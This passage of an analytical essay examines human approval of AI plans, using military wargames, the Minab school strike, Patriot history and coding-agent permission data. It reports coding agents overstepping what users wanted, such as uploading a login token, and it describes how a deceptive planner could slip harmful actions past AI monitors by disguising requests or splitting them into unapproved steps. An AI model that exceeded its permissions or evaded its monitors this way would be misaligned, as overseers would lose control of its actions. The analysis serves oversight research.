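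These figures are only a rough guide, because the officials' numbers don't agree. The department reports 30 times as many options as human teams produced, but ten options to three is about three times as many. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the program, as saying that the machines were sixteen times faster, while Claude's figures work out to 120 times. The two men may have been describing different companies' tools.

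Officials also described the quality of the options differently. Ohlund said the software made about as many errors as people did, after only two weeks of development. Claude said not all of its options were viable, giving the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud, where the weapon's sensor would not work properly. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent.

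DASH 3, held later in 2025, covered broader plans, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's plans.

The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organizers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their training, involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages to learn beforehand and often forgot or misremembered the material. The company with the best tool had reformatted all of the briefing data so that its software could process it. Choosing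 a course of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Still, planners in a real war would probably face unfamiliar problems too, and AI systems have improved a good deal since 2025.

The main weakness of DASH for this question is that it measured how well people and machines produce plans. The published accounts give no figure for how often operators noticed an invalid plan before accepting it. MASH, a follow-up wargame in 2026, may not provide one either, since the early results Ohlund described to DefenseScoop were again about faster decisions and more options.

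### Reviewers will approve the summary

A reviewer who can't read the whole plan in time has to rely on a summary. The reviewer then judges the action as the summary describes it and can't catch a mistake that the summary leaves out. Admiral Less approved the Vincennes's shot this way, based on a spoken report of an F-14 that he couldn't check.

The AI tools in DASH 2 gave battle managers a ranked list, often with reasons for the ranking. According to DefenseScoop, the reasons made the managers more confident. Reasons can help a reviewer find a mistake only if they cover the part that is wrong. A manager who reads that a weapon is in range and suits the target may not think to check for clouds.

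Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software for a user, provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can present a plan before it starts and ask permission for individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans but only 3 percent of the permission requests.

This may mean that users closely examine the plan, which summarizes the commands that will follow, and then approve the commands themselves with little scrutiny. But most commands are harmless, especially after the user has corrected the plan, and a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. The 39 percent does show that people don't automatically approve every AI plan when they have time to read it and care about the result.

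Researchers could test the prediction more directly by giving reviewers plans that each contain one serious error, with half of the errors visible in the summary and half only in the details. If reviewers under a tight deadline caught both kinds equally often, the prediction would be wrong.

Witnesses raised the same concern before Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more concerned with how systems fail and whether anyone can reconstruct their recommendations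 afterward. He added that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can greatly change its output, so a reviewer's experience with similar plans may be a poor guide to the next one.

The witnesses made these arguments without measurements of how often reviewers miss errors. Much of the concern came from a strike on a school.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 120 children to more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and officials confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump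 administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings.

The military also used AI in choosing targets for the campaign. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 13,000 targets.

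Nobody has publicly established that AI selected the school or caused the mistake. Futurism, summarizing the Times, says that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. Officials called the mistake human error regardless of what the inquiry found, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. "Human error" doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because wrongly approving an AI recommendation is also a human error.

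Other reported details come from unnamed sources or from findings the government has not released. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note about changes at the site and that its systems didn't share information with one another. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

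If these reports are right, reading the strike plan more carefully might not have helped, because the plan would have matched the military's outdated records. A reviewer would have needed to compare new satellite images with old ones. According to Semafor, the images showed new walls and a separate entrance. In this respect the case resembles that of the Iranian crew with the misaligned radar in 2020 more than that of the Vincennes.

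AI may still have contributed by increasing the number of targets until people had too little time for each. The Decoder reports that Maven, using Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If 20 reviewers had divided those targets and worked around the clock, they would have had about 29 minutes for each. But neither the number of reviewers nor the number of targets that people had checked before the war is public.

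### Shortcuts for urgent cases will spread

Organizations build a way to skip approval when there is no time for it. People can then use it in slower cases too, because it saves effort and usually nothing bad happens. Use of Patriot's automatic mode spread this way, and by 2003 the Army was using it routinely in a war with few missiles.

Users of coding agents have done something similar. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that bypasses these requests. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

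OpenAI has found the same habit among users of its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that frustration with constant approval requests leads people to give the agent full access or write very broad rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python."

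These figures are better evidence that shortcuts spread than that they start with the fastest cases. The coding shortcuts were mostly a convenience from the beginning, and users had a reasonable excuse for them because most of the requests they skipped were harmless.

People can give up consent without giving up control. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from consent to an active veto. A veto works better with a coding agent than it did with Patriot, because a user can stop the agent mid-task and tell it to do something else.

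It is harder to tell how much review finished code gets. Amplifying (2026), which tracks AI-written code on GitHub, estimates that only 3.5 percent of Codex's accepted changes had a recorded review first. Developers may look at a change without leaving a record, so the share actually reviewed is probably higher.

Minab might be an example from war, if officials skipped a required recheck by using a procedure meant for urgent targets. The public reports support only the claim that they skipped the recheck, and that claim rests on unnamed sources.

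An organization that created an emergency route around approval could test this prediction by checking the route's use two years later. If people still used it only for the kind of emergency it was built for, without anyone policing them, that would count against the prediction and make the Patriot history look more like a peculiarity of one army.

### A second look will fail if reviewers misread what comes next

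In April 2003, keeping Patriot launchers on standby failed as a safeguard because the officer who ordered them to ready status didn't realize that they would then fire. Someone reviewing an AI's plan can make the same mistake by approving one step without realizing that the approval also releases the next one.

The broad rules that coding users write carry this kind of risk. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" permits almost everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, even though the rule looks limited. Anthropic says that 43 percent of active command-line users have a rule of this type, but does not say how many of them understand the consequences.

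Anthropic's newer "auto mode" could create a trap much like the one with the launchers. In this mode an AI classifier checks the agent's commands, and Claude Code ignores the user's very broad rules for running commands without approval, so that commands can't skip the check. Those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. If one of them covers Python, a user who switches to manual approval because something looks suspicious might let the agent's Python commands run unchecked. Anthropic doesn't report any accident of this kind, and a user who remembered the rule could delete it.

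AI reviewers can also misjudge what an approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing a classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17 percent). In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

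An organization could test this prediction by asking reviewers to write down, before each approval, what they expect the system to do next. If second looks failed just as often among reviewers who answered correctly, misreading the system would not explain the failures.

### Wrong approvals will cluster where emergencies are rare

When real emergencies are rare, false ones make up a larger share of the urgent proposals that reach a reviewer, as they did with Patriot's false alarms in 2003. If the reviewer still acts as if most alarms are real, a larger share of their approvals will be mistaken, though a long and intense war could still produce more wrong approvals in total.

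Reviewers may also get worse when errors are rare. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace manual approval with its own classifier. The drop over time may be partly an artifact if the people who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, at 5 percent, human approval had almost no effect by then.

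Judging by the DASH results, planners could face the same problem. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are valid, a reviewer sees an invalid one about once in 33 plans. Henley reports that operators' trust grew steadily during DASH 3. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. That attitude is healthy if she keeps looking for the missing 20 percent, which may become harder as the plans improve.

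The Minab strike doesn't fit this prediction well. It came on a day with many real targets, and nobody has described it as a response to a false emergency. A better test would be to log every urgent plan an organization approves and judge later whether each emergency was real. The prediction would be false if the share of approvals that were mistaken was no higher in quiet months than in busy ones.

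### After an accident, authority will move upward

Retraining reviewers or redesigning their software takes years, but a commander can change who approves an action with a single order. The Air Force changed who approved Patriot launches this way after the F/A-18 was lost. If commanders did the same with AI plans, some good plans would expire before anyone approved them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes an effort since the war with Iran to set rules for AI systems that support commanders' decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. Controls of this kind would move authority over the rules to a higher level but could leave individual approvals where they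 are.

The White House pushed in the other direction with its June 2026 memorandum on military AI, issued three months after the first reports that the United States was responsible for Minab. It isn't publicly known whether the military has changed who must approve a target.

In software, the authority to approve actions has moved from people to AI. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agent went too far, such as uploading an engineer's login token. It responded by having an AI classifier approve actions, and in August 2026 it began making this the default for many users. OpenAI's Auto-review does much the same. These accidents were small compared with a shoot-down, though, and a company that slowed its product would risk losing customers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

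The prediction has little support outside air defense so far. It would be wrong if approval stayed with the same people at the same level after a deadly accident with an approved AI plan. It would also be wrong if authority moved upward without causing more delays or missed opportunities. Minab could become the first clear counterexample.

### Where the analogy fails

Plans are often easier to stop than missiles in flight. A software team can restore an earlier version of its code, and a company can pause a construction project. Commanders can cancel an air strike for hours beforehand, but they can't undo it afterward. Reviewers can be quicker with the steps they can reverse and should keep most of their time for the others.

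Deadlines for reviewing plans are also more often a matter of choice than deadlines in air defense. Captain Rogers could not control how fast the airliner approached, but the DASH organizers chose to give participants an hour, and the United States chose the day its campaign against Iran began. Where nobody is attacking, the simplest remedy for a rushed review is to delay carrying out the plan. Commanders may resist this if they think an enemy with faster planning will act first, and sometimes they will be right.

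However, plans are harder to check than tracks. A crew can sometimes catch a false report about a track by checking one or two readings. But a plan can be wrong even when each part is right, for example if two flights need the same refueling aircraft at the same time. A plan with twelve parts has 66 pairs that could conflict (12 × 11 ÷ 2). At 15 seconds per pair, checking them all would take another 16.5 minutes, nearly all of the review time in the table's best case.

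AI can help with this checking. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an illustrative example from OpenAI's internal use, a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which need approval. The AI reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. The agent then finds a safer route in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. A person who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to think about each one.

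A person who reviews only what an AI reviewer flags never sees the dangerous actions it wrongly approves. Having people check everything as well would have added very little in Anthropic's study. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6 percent, compared with 89 percent for the classifier alone. People might add more if they reviewed a few whole plans carefully instead of hundreds of commands.

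The most troubling difference is that an AI planner can argue for its plan. A radar track may mislead a crew, but it doesn't come with a well-written explanation of why they should fire. Anthropic hid the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead to a bad decision. The classifier receives only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse.

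This conflicts somewhat with Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans, and with the DASH tools that gave reasons for their rankings. People probably need explanations to understand a complicated plan. As a compromise, reviewers could look at the proposed actions and write down their concerns before reading the planner's justification, much as the West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice.

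Even that would not protect reviewers from a planner that was deliberately hiding something. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not defend against such a planner, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage in steps that don't need approval. One of Drexler's readers similarly objected that reading a plan isn't enough to show that it is honest, and that people would also have to examine what happened inside the AI system when it wrote the plan. A reviewer with only a few minutes could not do that alone, so somebody would have to do it in advance or build a tool that does it quickly.
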